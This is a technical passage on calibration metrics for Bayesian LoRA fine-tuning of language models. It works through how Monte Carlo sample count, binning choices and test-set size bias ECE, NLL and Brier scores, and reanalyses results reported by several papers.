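The second test changes the notation. In Circuit Logic, a model has to work out whether a logical circuit outputs true or false for given inputs, and the same problem can appear as a diagram made of text characters or as a logical formula. Fine-tuning raises accuracy from 38.7% to 84.2%, a much larger effect than on the older datasets. With every method, models fine-tuned on diagrams also do well on formulas, but the reverse is not true. The difficulty of a shift therefore depends on its direction, and a correction that works in one direction may fail in the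 other.

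## What does the number of Monte Carlo samples do to the scores?

Averaging more draws of the weights improves a Bayesian method's expected NLL and Brier score on both familiar and unfamiliar questions, but it can move ECE in either direction. Extra draws tend to lower the model's average confidence and never raise it in expectation. Lower confidence improves calibration if the model is overconfident and harms it if the model is already calibrated. ECE therefore depends on the number of draws, N, and papers that compare methods don't always use the same N for each.

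### What averaging does to a single question

For one question, suppose the probability of option $k$ has mean $p_k$ and variance $V_k$ over all possible draws. The average of $N$ independent draws then has expected value $p_k$ and variance $V_k/N$, so it is an unbiased estimate of $p_k$ at every $N$, even with a single draw.

Confidence is the largest of these averaged probabilities, and it is biased upwards because the option with the largest average is often one that happened to receive high probabilities in those particular draws. Suppose that on a four-option question, each draw puts 70% on an option picked at random and 10% on each of the others. Every option then has an expected probability of 25%, the same as guessing. But the model's confidence is 70% with one draw, and averages 47.5% with two and 42% with four. It approaches 25% as the number of draws grows.

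The Brier score has an exact rule. Its expected value with N draws is its limit plus the summed variance divided by N:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Brier}_N] = \text{Brier}_\infty + \frac{1}{N}\sum_k V_k.$$

For NLL there is an approximate rule. Let $p$ be the mean probability of the right answer, $V$ its variance and $\bar p$ its average over N draws. Expanding the logarithm around $p$ gives

$$-\ln \bar p \approx -\ln p - \frac{\bar p - p}{p} + \frac{(\bar p - p)^2}{2p^2}.$$

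The middle term averages to zero and the last to $V/(2Np^2)$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{NLL}_N] \approx \text{NLL}_\infty + \frac{V}{2Np^2}.$$

If the right answer has a mean probability of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.2 across draws, the excess NLL is about 0.010 with four draws and 0.004 with ten. Some published differences are similarly small. On ARC-Challenge, for example, the method of Lin and colleagues has an NLL of 0.77 and BLoB has 0.78.

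The excess is much larger when only a few draws give the right answer a substantial probability. Suppose nine draws in ten give the right answer a probability of 0.002 and the tenth gives it 0.48. The expected NLL is then 4.77 with four draws, 3.91 with ten and 3.00 in the limit. Even with ten draws, there is a 35% chance that they all give 0.002. The approximate formula underestimates the expected NLL here, giving 3.41 for ten draws, because it is accurate only when the average over the draws stays close to its mean. If such questions are more common under distribution shift, an N that is large enough for familiar questions may be too small for the shifted data.

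Increasing N can't make either score worse in expectation. Leaving out each of N + 1 draws in turn gives N + 1 averages of N draws, and the mean of these averages is the average of all N + 1 draws. Both scores are convex functions of the predicted probabilities, so the score of the full average is never worse than the mean score of the smaller averages. This holds for each question, whether or not the posterior is accurate, so it also holds under distribution shift. But it applies only to changing N within one method, and a poor posterior can still do worse than standard LoRA at any N.

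The largest probability is also a convex function, so the same argument shows that expected confidence never rises as N increases. ECE can rise or fall, because it measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, and N can change both.

### When more draws improve calibration

In a hypothetical set of two-option questions, half of all draws give option A a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.3. Its mean probability is therefore 0.6, and it is right on 60% of the questions.

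With one draw, the model either chooses A with 90% confidence and is right 60% of the time, or chooses B with 70% confidence and is right 40% of the time. It is overconfident by 30 points in both cases. With two draws, the average probability of A is 90% a quarter of the time, 60% half the time and 30% a quarter of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated when the average is 60%, so its ECE halves to 15 points.

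| Draws | Average confidence (%) | ECE (points) | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 30 | 0.925 | 0.660 |
| 2 | 70 | 15 | 0.799 | 0.570 |
| 4 | 65 | 11.3 | 0.729 | 0.525 |
| 10 | 61 | 7.4 | 0.693 | 0.498 |
| Limit | 60 | 0 | 0.673 | 0.480 |

The ECE values use a separate bin for each distinct confidence. With ten draws, the Brier score has achieved nine tenths of its improvement, as the formula predicts, but about a quarter of the original ECE remains. ECE converges more slowly here because it depends on the size of the error in each average, which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, whereas the excess Brier score depends on the squared error. In a real test set with many kinds of questions, some of these errors would cancel within bins.

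Evaluated with two draws, this model would appear substantially overconfident, even though its full posterior is perfectly calibrated. Using too few draws can therefore account for part of the ECE reported for a Bayesian method.

### When more draws make ECE worse

Now suppose that each question has two options, and each draw independently gives the right one a probability of 0.8 on 80% of questions and 0.2 on the rest. With a single draw, the model always has 80% confidence in its answer and is right 80% of the time, so its ECE is zero.

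With two draws, both favour the right option 64% of the time and the wrong one 4% of the time. When they agree, the model has 80% confidence but is right 94% of the time. In the remaining 32% of cases, the draws disagree, each option averages 0.5 and the model guesses. Its ECE is 0.68 × (94.1 − 80) = 9.6 points. As the number of draws grows, the right option's average approaches 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so in the limit the model is always right, with 68% confidence.

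| Draws | Accuracy (%) | Average confidence (%) | ECE (points) | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.320 |
| 2 | 80.0 | 70.4 | 9.6 | 0.429 | 0.262 |
| 4 | 89.6 | 68.9 | 20.7 | 0.404 | 0.234 |
| 10 | 98.0 | 68.1 | 30.0 | 0.392 | 0.216 |
| Limit | 100.0 | 68.0 | 32.0 | 0.386 | 0.205 |

ECE ranks a single draw, which is wrong on a fifth of the questions, above an average that is never wrong. NLL and the Brier score correctly rank the average higher.

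The same thing happens whenever each draw is calibrated and averaging improves accuracy. Calibrated draws have an average confidence equal to their average accuracy. The confidence of an averaged prediction can't exceed the average confidence of its draws, so across all predictions it averages at most the draws' average accuracy. If the averaged predictions are more accurate than that, they are underconfident overall, and their ECE is at least as large as the gain in accuracy. In the example, ten draws raise accuracy by 18 points and ECE by 30.

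Statisticians knew of this problem before it came up for neural networks. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining Probability Forecasts* that a weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts is never calibrated. Wu and Gales (2021) found in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* that calibrated neural networks don't necessarily produce a calibrated ensemble.

The average can be calibrated and more accurate than the individual draws only if those draws are overconfident. Fine-tuned language models usually are, which is one reason averaging tends to lower their ECE. But calibrating each draw first, for example with its own temperature, may make the average underconfident. It is safer to average first and then fit a temperature to the averaged probabilities. The temperature should be fitted with the same N that the model will use in practice, because one fitted to ten draws would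 probably be too low for two.

### How many draws do researchers use?

Papers on Bayesian LoRA most often use ten Monte Carlo samples. The table shows how many samples, or ensemble members, were used to compute the published scores.

| Paper | Method | N |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Monte Carlo dropout | 10 |
| Yang and colleagues | Ensembles of adapters or checkpoints | 3 |
| Shi and colleagues | BLoB, training-free Bayesianization | 10 |
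| Samplawski and colleagues | All sampling methods and ensembles | 10 |
| Lin and colleagues | Their method, on question answering and mathematics | 4 |
| Lin and colleagues | Their method, on WikiText-2 | up to 2 |
| Lin and colleagues | BLoB and C-LoRA, as baselines | 10 |

The main tables of Lin and colleagues thus compare their method at N = 4 with BLoB at N = 10. This puts their method at a disadvantage on NLL, because six more draws could only improve its expected NLL. It isn't clear which method the difference in N favours on ECE. If their model is still overconfident at N = 4, more draws would probably lower its ECE, but if it is underconfident, they would raise it.

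The same applies to their comparison with C-LoRA, a method that makes the uncertainty in the adapter depend on the question. On the six standard datasets with Llama-2-7B, C-LoRA has an average ECE of 4.9 points with ten draws, and their method has 5.0 with four. C-LoRA has the lower ECE on four of the datasets, and their method has the lower NLL on four. The 0.15-point difference in average ECE is too small to rank the methods when the number of draws also differs.

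### Averaged weights are not averaged predictions

Some methods can also make predictions without sampling, by using the posterior mean as fixed weights. Lin and colleagues offer this as a deterministic mode that runs as fast as standard LoRA. This mode differs from N = 1, which uses one random draw from the posterior instead of its mean. It also approximates the average prediction poorly when the draws disagree, because the softmax is nonlinear.

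Shi and colleagues tested how this shortcut affects the scores of Llama-3.1-8B. They discarded the standard deviations that BLoB had learned, kept only the mean weights, and compared the result with BLoB's usual average over ten draws. They fine-tuned the model on OpenBookQA before testing it on MMLU's chemistry questions. The other rows are in-distribution tests.

| Test questions | ECE, mean weights | ECE, ten draws | NLL, mean weights | NLL, ten draws |
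|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 12.4 | 5.4 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| ARC-Easy | 4.9 | 2.7 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| WinoGrande-medium | 9.4 | 4.3 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.4 | 2.9 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Chemistry | 26.7 | 16.7 | 1.53 | 1.34 |

Averaging over draws roughly halves ECE on the four familiar datasets and lowers it by 10 points on chemistry, so most of BLoB's calibration advantage disappears in the fast mode. But the mean weights are slightly more accurate on the four familiar datasets, by 0.3 to 1.9 points. We can't tell from this comparison whether two or four draws would have been enough.

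Single draws and averages also differ in training. Lin and colleagues take several draws in each training step, but they average the log-likelihoods of the draws instead of the probabilities, so the data term in their loss is the expected NLL of a single draw, however many they take. BLoB's loss has the same form, with one draw per step. Both methods therefore fit the noise level to single draws, but they average several draws at test time, when the same noise does less harm.

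Training-free Bayesianization has a similar mismatch. It searches for the largest noise that leaves NLL almost unchanged, and Shi and colleagues define that NLL as an expectation over single draws. A search that scored the average of ten draws would usually accept more noise. The mismatch might be one reason the method removed only part of the overconfidence of the Qwen3 models.

### A comparison of one draw with two

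Lin and colleagues vary N in only one experiment, on WikiText-2, where each prediction is a single token. The table gives their results on the test articles.

| Method | NLL | Brier score | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LoRA | 1.75 | 0.52 | 1.48 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, N = 4 | 1.70 | 0.50 | 1.59 |
| Their method, N = 1 | 1.71 | 0.51 | 1.51 |
| Their method, N = 2 | 1.66 | 0.48 | 1.41 |

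All three scores improve from one draw to two. With one draw, the method's ECE is slightly worse than standard LoRA's, so its small advantage on this test appears only with the second draw. On the validation articles, its ECE is already lower than standard LoRA's with one draw (1.46 versus 1.68).

The rule for the Brier score lets us estimate how much further draws would improve it. If the excess is $V/N$, going from one draw to two removes half of it, and going to four would remove three quarters. The estimated limit is then twice the score at N = 2 minus the score at N = 1, which is 2 × 0.48 − 0.51 = 0.45 for the Brier score. The same calculation gives a limit of about 1.61 for NLL. ECE can't be extrapolated this way.

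The estimates assume that the same trained model produced both rows. It may not have, because Lin and colleagues also use N as a training setting, and a model trained with two draws per step could differ from one trained with one. The size of the improvement also gives some reason for doubt. Averaging alone would lower NLL by 0.05 only if the probability of the right token varied by about 45% of its mean from draw to draw, which is a lot for an adapter with small amounts of noise.

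### What does each draw cost?

In most methods, each draw requires another pass through the whole model, because changing the weights in an early layer changes the input to every later one. Samplawski and colleagues run their ten passes one after another, which keeps peak memory about the same as for standard LoRA but makes answering much slower. None of the sampling methods they tested was significantly faster than the others.

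Lin and colleagues measured the time to answer questions from WinoGrande-medium, relative to standard LoRA.

| Method | N | Relative time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard LoRA | 1 | 1.0 |
| Their method | 2 | 1.5 |
| Their method | 4 | 2.8 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 4 | about 4 |
| BLoB | 4 | about 6.3 |
| Laplace, output layer | drawn at the logits | about 1.9 |
| Laplace, all layers | drawn at the logits | about 4.4 |

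In their method, each additional draw adds the equivalent of about 0.64 of a standard pass. This is probably because a graphics processor can handle several draws more efficiently together than separately, although they don't explain the figure.

The times in the table are for BLoB with N = 4, but its reported ECE and NLL use N = 10. If time grows in proportion to N, BLoB would take about 16 times as long as standard LoRA to produce those scores. A comparison at equal computing time would be between four draws of the paper's method and roughly two of BLoB. The measured times probably depend heavily on the code, since Samplawski and colleagues found no comparable gap between BLoB and dropout.

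To save time, a system could answer with the mean weights and take Monte Carlo samples only when its confidence is close to a threshold, such as 90% if a doctor reviews diagnoses below that level. This would miss some confident mistakes, because the mean weights can produce very high confidence on a question where the samples disagree.

### Why Laplace-LoRA can draw cheaply

Laplace-LoRA avoids repeated passes because its linear approximation gives a Gaussian distribution over the logits, from which Yang and colleagues draw directly. The mean of this distribution is the output $f$ of the trained model, and its covariance is

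$$\Lambda = J^{\top} \Sigma J.$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the weights, and $J$ contains the gradient of every logit with respect to every adapter weight. For a four-option question, $\Lambda$ is only a $4 \times 4$ matrix, although $\Sigma$ covers about 6 million weights.

To draw from this distribution, one factorises $\Lambda$ into $LL^{\top}$, where $L$ is a triangular matrix, and computes

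$$\tilde f = f + L\xi,$$

where $\xi$ is a list of four independent standard normal numbers. The softmax of $\tilde f$ is one sampled prediction. Once $\Lambda$ is known, each draw takes a few dozen multiplications, so a thousand draws cost almost nothing compared with one pass through the model. The expensive part is $\Lambda$ itself, which requires the gradient of each option's logit. This explains why the all-layer version takes over four times as long as standard LoRA whatever the value of N. In the tests by Samplawski and colleagues, it also needed far more memory than the other methods, and the difference grew with the size of the model.

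Laplace-LoRA can therefore make the error from finite N negligible, but its linear approximation introduces an error that more draws don't reduce. Yang and colleagues cite several earlier studies that found drawing the weights themselves to be less accurate than the linear approximation when the posterior is a Laplace approximation. The Gaussian describes the weights well only close to the trained values, and a draw from further away can produce a network that works badly.

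### Are random draws needed at all?

Closed-form approximations replace the random draws with a formula. Yang and colleagues compared two of them with two kinds of sampling, on Llama-2-7B and the six standard datasets. Joint sampling uses the full covariance $\Lambda$, while independent sampling uses only the variance of each logit and ignores how the logits vary together. The first formula, the probit approximation described earlier, divides each logit by a number that grows with its variance. The second, the Laplace bridge, converts the Gaussian over logits into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities with a simple formula for its mean.

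Joint sampling consistently had the highest accuracy, and its NLL was among the best. The Laplace bridge was often the worst, and the probit approximation and independent sampling sometimes underperformed. This is probably because all three ignore the covariances between logits.

A two-option example shows how much these covariances can matter. Suppose the logits are 2 and 0, each with a variance of 4. If we ignore the variance, the confidence is 88%.

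| How the logits vary | Joint sampling | Independent sampling | Probit | Laplace bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together | 88% | 73% | 78% | 88% |
| Independently | 73% | 73% | 78% | 88% |
| In opposite directions | 68% | 73% | 78% | 88% |

Each entry is the probability of the preferred option, averaged over many draws. If the logits always rise and fall together, the difference between them is fixed, so the probabilities don't change from draw to draw and the confidence should stay at 88%. If they vary in opposite directions, their difference is very uncertain and the confidence should fall to 68%. Only joint sampling gives different confidences in these two cases.

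The Laplace bridge has a further weakness. In the version that Yang and colleagues give, the parameter for option $i$ is

$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{\Lambda_{ii}}\left(1 - \frac{2}{C} + \frac{e^{f_i}}{C^2}\sum_j e^{-f_j}\right),$$

where $C$ is the number of options. The predicted probability is $\alpha_i$ divided by the sum of all the parameters. If every logit has the same variance, that variance cancels, so the prediction is the same however uncertain the model is. With two options, it equals the ordinary softmax, and the method doesn't correct overconfidence at all. Logit variances in a real model are rarely exactly equal, but this may help to explain the poor results.

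Closed-form approximations are attractive when each Monte Carlo draw requires a pass through the model. They save very little time for Laplace-LoRA, because each draw takes almost no computation once $\Lambda$ is available.

### How to measure the noise from random draws

Two evaluations of the same model on the same questions give different scores if they use different Monte Carlo samples. To measure this noise, a tester can keep the trained adapter and the questions fixed, repeat the whole evaluation with new samples and take the standard deviation of the scores. This standard deviation doesn't include the noise from a finite test set or the differences between training runs.

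Repeating the evaluation measures the noise but doesn't remove the bias caused by a small N. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, a hundred evaluations with one draw each would all give an ECE of around 30 points, and so would their average. Averaging the predictions from those hundred draws before computing ECE would bring the ECE close to zero. A small standard deviation across repeats therefore doesn't show that N is large enough.

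A tester who saves the individual predictions can study both effects with one large evaluation. They could run 40 draws, store every option's probability from each and then compute the scores for random subsets of 1, 2, 4 or 10 draws. This would show how each score changes with N and how much it varies between subsets. For the Brier score, even a small N is enough to estimate its limit as N grows. The tester computes the variance of each option's probability across the N draws (dividing by N − 1), adds up these variances over the options, divides the sum by N and subtracts the result from the question's Brier score.

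How much the noise averages out over a test set depends on whether questions share the same draws. Suppose the confidence in each answer has a standard deviation of 10 points and the test has 1,172 questions, like ARC-Challenge. If each question gets its own draws, the average confidence varies by only about 0.3 points between evaluations. If all questions share the same draws and their confidences rise and fall together, it varies by the full 10 points. Real cases lie in between. *BLoB* (2024) makes sampling more efficient with Flipout, which randomly flips the signs of the shared noise in a different pattern for each example in a batch, so examples processed together don't all receive the same noise.

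An evaluation with several sources of randomness needs a design that separates them. In the radiology test of Samplawski and colleagues, each of the ten evaluations per model used new image noise and new draws of the weights, so we can't tell from the spread of the results how much each contributes. Repeating the evaluation on one fixed set of noisy images would isolate the effect of the draws. The variance between the four models' averages, minus a tenth of the variance between repeats because each average covers ten evaluations, would then estimate how much variance training adds.

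To test stability, Lin and colleagues ran their method with five random seeds on ARC-Easy, using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and four draws per question. ECE ranged from 0.76 to 0.88 points, and NLL ranged from 0.1345 to 0.1349 with a standard deviation of about 0.00015. If each run used fresh draws, the variation between runs is an upper limit on the noise from the draws.

The same figure indicates how much more draws could help. On each question, the random error in NLL has a variance of about $V/(Np^2)$, which is twice the excess NLL from the approximate rule. If errors on different questions are roughly independent, the variance of the average NLL is that quantity, averaged over the questions and divided by their number $n$. The excess NLL is therefore at most about

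$$\frac{n s^2}{2} = \frac{2{,}376 \times 0.00015^2}{2} \approx 0.00003,$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation between runs. With one draw instead of four, it would be about 0.0001. Five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$, but even if the true value were three times as large, the excess with one draw would still be only about 0.001.

On this dataset, the draws give nearly the same predictions, so one would do about as well as four. Any calibration advantage over standard LoRA there would have to come from how the method trains the model rather than from averaging predictions. The WikiText-2 results suggest that averaging does help, since a second draw lowers NLL by 0.05. The models and tasks differ, but varying the number of draws with one fixed adapter would show whether averaging or training is responsible in each case.

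## How much of a reported ECE comes from binning and small test sets?

Binning can lower ECE by hiding miscalibration, while a small test set tends to raise it. Three of the smaller test sets in the Bayesian LoRA papers have 145, 299 and 500 questions. On these sets, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of roughly 3 to 9 points. Many published differences between methods are only one to four points, so on these sets they are weak evidence that one method is better calibrated.

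### How binning hides miscalibration

Errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. With 15 equal-width bins, one bin runs from 80% to 86.7%. Suppose half of a model's answers in this bin have 81% confidence and are right 86% of the time, and the other half have 86% confidence and are right 81% of the time. The model is miscalibrated by 5 points at both confidence levels, but its average confidence and average accuracy are both 83.5%, so the bin's gap is zero.

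More questions would not reveal this error. Let $g$ be the accuracy minus the confidence at a given confidence level. In every bin $B_m$,

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[g \mid B_m]\,\bigr| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,|g|\;\big|\;B_m\bigr].$$

The left side is the gap after binning, and the right side is the average true gap. Summing over the bins shows that the binned value for the whole population can't exceed the true calibration error. The two are equal if $g$ never changes sign within a bin. Binning therefore lowers the measured error by almost nothing for a model that is overconfident at nearly every level of confidence, as standard LoRA models often are. It can lower the measured error more after a correction has removed the general overconfidence and left small errors in both directions.

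Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, prove that for two-outcome problems, the loss from using $B$ equal-width bins is at most $(1+L)/B$, where $L$ is the fastest rate at which accuracy can change as confidence changes. For 15 bins and $L = 1$, the limit is about 13 percentage points, but the actual loss is usually far smaller.

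The same inequality shows that splitting a bin in two never lowers ECE, either in the population or on a given test set. ECE therefore can't fall when the number of equal-width bins goes from 15 to 30, because every bin is split in half. Going from 10 to 15 moves the bin boundaries instead, so ECE can rise or fall.

### Why does a perfectly calibrated model have a positive ECE?

Even a perfectly calibrated model rarely gets exactly the expected number of answers right in each bin. Getting more or fewer right by chance raises ECE either way, so these deviations don't cancel across bins.

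To estimate the size of this effect, suppose $n$ questions fall equally into $B$ bins, with $n/B$ in each. An answer that is right with probability $p$ has an outcome of 1 or 0, with standard deviation $s = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This is 0.4 when $p$ is 80%. The average of $n/B$ such outcomes has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{B/n}$. For a calibrated model, the bin's gap is roughly normal with a mean of zero, and the absolute value of such a quantity averages $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8, times its standard deviation. Every bin has the same expected gap, so

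$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ECE}] \approx s\sqrt{\frac{2B}{\pi n}}.$$

On four-option questions, only 12 of the usual 15 bins can contain answers, so the third column of the table uses $B = 12$, with $s = 0.4$. All values are expected ECEs, in points, for a perfectly calibrated model.

| Test set | Questions | Equally filled bins | Concentrated confidences |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU electrical engineering | 145 | 9.2 | 5.9 |
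| ARC-Challenge, validation | 299 | 6.4 | 4.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| ARC-Challenge, test | 1,172 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| ARC-Easy, test | 2,376 | 2.3 | 1.5 |

Real confidences rarely fill the bins equally. If bin $m$ holds a share $w_m$ of the answers and their outcomes have standard deviation $s_m$, the same steps give

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ECE}] \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}\,\sum_m \sqrt{w_m}\,s_m.$$

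The last column applies this to a model that puts three quarters of its answers in the top bin, with an average confidence of 97%, and spreads the rest evenly over the eleven bins below. The expected ECE is about a third lower because the crowded top bin has little random error, but it is still 4.1 points on 299 questions. The two-option tests fill at most eight bins and have more questions, so the first formula gives 2.5 points for WinoGrande and 1.6 for BoolQ.

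*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes this upward bias as overfitting to the test labels. ECE estimates the accuracy in each bin, then uses the same answers to measure the gap between that accuracy and the model's confidence. A chance run of correct answers in a bin therefore counts as miscalibration, just as an overfitted model reproduces noise in its training data as if it were a pattern.

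### What if the model really is miscalibrated?

The bias that a small test set adds to ECE is largest when the true gap between confidence and accuracy is small. If a model is badly overconfident in a bin, chance makes the measured gap larger or smaller but rarely changes its sign, so the random errors average out. The expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated model therefore can't simply be subtracted from a reported ECE.

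Suppose a test has 299 questions split equally among 12 bins, and a model is overconfident by the same amount in every bin. With $s = 0.4$, the random error in each bin has a standard deviation of 8 points.

| True gap in every bin | Expected ECE | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 9.3 | 1.3 |
| 16 | 16.1 | 0.1 |

A model with a true calibration error of 4 points has an expected ECE only 0.8 points higher than a perfectly calibrated one. Small test sets therefore shrink the measured differences between well-calibrated methods, which makes it hard to tell which is best. They barely affect the comparison with an uncorrected model that has an ECE of 26.

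ECE also varies from one test set to another. Its standard deviation is about $0.6\,s/\sqrt{n}$ for a perfectly calibrated model. For a model that is clearly overconfident in every bin, it is about $s/\sqrt{n}$, because each additional right answer then lowers ECE. On 299 questions, these standard deviations are 1.4 and 2.3 points. Neither expression depends on the number of bins, so using fewer bins reduces the bias but doesn't make ECE much more stable.

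### How large is the bias in simulations?

Measuring the bias requires knowing the true calibration error, which is impossible with a real model and a finite test set, so Roelofs and colleagues used simulation. They took the outputs of ten image classifiers, covering four network designs and three datasets. For each classifier, they fitted one curve to how often each confidence occurred and another to how accuracy depended on confidence. They could then compute the true calibration error from the curves, draw 1,000 artificial test sets of any chosen size, and compare the average measured error with the true one.

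One study found that the bias in measured ECE grows as the true error shrinks and is largest for perfectly calibrated models. With 15 equal-width bins and 5,000 examples, a perfectly calibrated model could still have a measured error of 2 points. With 200 examples, a measured error of 12 points could correspond to a true error of 5 or 8 points, depending on how the confidences were distributed.

These figures use the squared form of ECE, in which random error has a somewhat different effect. For a perfectly calibrated model, the expected square of the measured error is

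$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ECE}_{\text{squared}}^2] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_m s_m^2,$$

where the sum covers all occupied bins. If confidences are spread evenly from 0 to 1 over 15 bins, this gives an error of about 2.2 points with 5,000 examples and 11 with 200. The first value agrees with the simulation. The second suggests why a measured 12 might mean a true 5, since the squares of the true error and the random error roughly add up, and 5² + 11² is close to 12².

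Roelofs and colleagues also compared equal-width bins with equal-mass bins, which each contain the same number of answers, and found that equal-mass bins consistently had less bias. They attribute this to confidences clustering near 100%, which leaves many equal-width bins with too few answers to estimate accuracy well.

It is less clear how much of this advantage carries over to ordinary ECE. In the squared form, if $s_m$ is the same, a bin with three answers contributes as much random error as a bin with three hundred, whereas in ordinary ECE the sparse bin has less influence. For the model with concentrated confidences from the earlier table, the approximate effect on 299 questions with 12 bins of each type is as follows.

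| Expected error of a perfectly calibrated model | Equal-width bins | Equal-mass bins |
|---|---|---|
| Squared form | 8.7 | 5.4 |
| Ordinary ECE | 4.1 | 3.8 |

In this example, equal-mass bins remove over a third of the bias in squared ECE but very little of the bias in ordinary ECE. Real confidence distributions and miscalibrated models may give different results.

Roelofs and colleagues also used the simulations to find how many examples it takes to detect miscalibration. They set a threshold that a perfectly calibrated model would exceed only 5% of the time, then checked how often miscalibrated models exceeded it. Detecting an error of 2 points took more than 10,000 examples. With fewer than 500, they could reliably detect only errors larger than 10 points. Several of the corrected models in the Bayesian LoRA tables have measured errors below 10 points on test sets of fewer than 500 examples.

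### How many bins should there be?

Few bins hide more miscalibration, and many bins add more random error. The best number therefore depends on the size of the test set and on the model. Futami and Fujisawa add their limit on the loss from binning to a limit on the effect of a finite test set. For equal-width bins, the expected difference between measured and true calibration error is at most

$$\frac{1+L}{B} + \sqrt{\frac{2B\ln 2}{n}}.$$

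The first term falls as $B$ grows, and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when $B$ is proportional to the cube root of $n$, so the best $B$ doubles when the number of questions increases eightfold. With $L = 1$, the best $B$ is about 12 for 145 questions, 15 for 299 and 39 for 5,000.

This does not establish that the usual 15 bins are best, because the formula minimises a worst-case limit rather than the actual error. With the same $B$ and $s = 0.4$, its second term is 3.7 times as large as the expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated model. Its first term can also greatly overstate the loss from binning, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated model. A single bin would give the most accurate ECE estimate for such a model, because there is no miscalibration for binning to hide. Roelofs and colleagues likewise found that four or fewer equal-mass bins worked best in their simulations of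 perfectly calibrated models.

*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) studies how many examples it takes to estimate the squared calibration error of a binned model to within half its value. With bins of similar size and a calibration error of $\varepsilon$, the usual estimator needs a number of examples proportional to $B/\varepsilon^2$, apart from logarithmic factors, where $B$ is the number of bins. An estimator that subtracts the expected bias needs only $\sqrt{B}/\varepsilon^2$. Quadrupling the number of bins therefore quadruples the number of examples needed with the first estimator but only doubles it with the second.

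These guarantees apply to the binned model, in which every answer in a bin has the same confidence, so they don't account for errors that binning has hidden. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, explain that no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of the original model's squared calibration error without an assumption about the data. However many confidences a test includes, accuracy could jump up and down between them. The constant $L$ relies on the assumption that accuracy changes smoothly with confidence, which rules out such jumps.

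### Can changing the bins reverse a ranking?

Binning can change which of two models looks better calibrated. In one example, each model gives 200 answers. Model A has 81% confidence in 100 answers and 89% in the other 100, and gets 85 of each group right. Model B has 85% confidence in all 200 and gets 166, or 83%, right.

| Number of equal-width bins | ECE of A | ECE of B | Lower ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
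| 10 | 0 | 2 | A |
| 15 | 4 | 2 | B |

With ten bins, all of A's answers fall in the bin between 80% and 90%, where its underconfidence and overconfidence cancel. With fifteen bins, the underconfident and overconfident answers fall in different bins, so the errors no longer cancel. B's answers stay in one bin, so its ECE doesn't change.

Random error can also reverse a ranking. Suppose model C is perfectly calibrated and spreads its confidences widely, while model D has 84% confidence in every answer and is right 80% of the time. On 299 questions, C has an expected ECE of 6.4 points with 12 equally filled bins and 3.2 with three. D has an expected ECE of about 4.1 with either number of bins, because all its answers fall in one bin. The miscalibrated model therefore tends to rank first with 12 bins and second with three. Small tests thus put methods that vary their confidence from question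 to question at a disadvantage, although such variation is one of the main aims of Bayesian fine-tuning.

Rankings of real methods can also depend on the bins. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* ranked several corrections for a Wide ResNet image classifier on CIFAR-10 while varying the number of bins. The rankings agreed with each other much better with equal-mass bins than with equal-width ones, so the paper recommends equal-mass bins. However, *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025), a tutorial, cites later work that found inconsistent rankings even with flexible bins like these.

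The choice of estimator can also lead researchers to choose the wrong correction. Roelofs and colleagues compared temperature scaling with histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed in its bin, and isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function. They used their fitted curves, rather than known true errors, to judge which correction was best for each of the ten image classifiers. Their own estimator uses as many equal-mass bins as it can while accuracy still rises from bin to bin. Researchers using it would have chosen that correction for seven of the classifiers, compared with only three using ordinary binning.

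Rankings are not always this fragile. In *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), the order of the methods stayed the same with 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins, and ECE changed little for most methods. Much of this stability probably comes from the number of predictions. A segmentation model labels every pixel of an image, so even a modest test set contains far more predictions than a multiple-choice test with a few hundred questions.

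### Published differences of one to four points

Yang and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B on 299 ARC-Challenge questions. The ECE was 4.6 points with temperature scaling, 5.6 with Laplace-LoRA on the output layer and 7.5 with Laplace-LoRA on all layers. In the two cases from the earlier table, a perfectly calibrated model would average between 4.1 and 6.4 points, with a standard deviation of a point or more. All three results are therefore compatible with perfect calibration, and they don't establish which method is best. Standard LoRA's ECE of 26.1 points is far outside this range.

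Lin and colleagues may have tested their own method on the 1,172 official test questions instead. If so, the comparison favours their method, because a perfectly calibrated model with equally filled bins has an expected ECE about 3 points lower on the larger set. Their method still has the higher ECE on this dataset, at 9.2 points, and with 1,172 questions almost all of that would be real miscalibration.

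Their search for better training settings later lowered this ECE to 6.1 points, but apparently on a smaller set. The ARC-Challenge accuracies from the search, 69.59%, 68.58% and 60.14%, correspond to 206, 203 and 178 right answers out of 296. This fits the 299-question validation set without an incomplete final batch of three. On so few questions, a perfectly calibrated model might again have an ECE of about 6.1 points. Choosing settings by their scores on the same questions also favours settings that scored well by chance.

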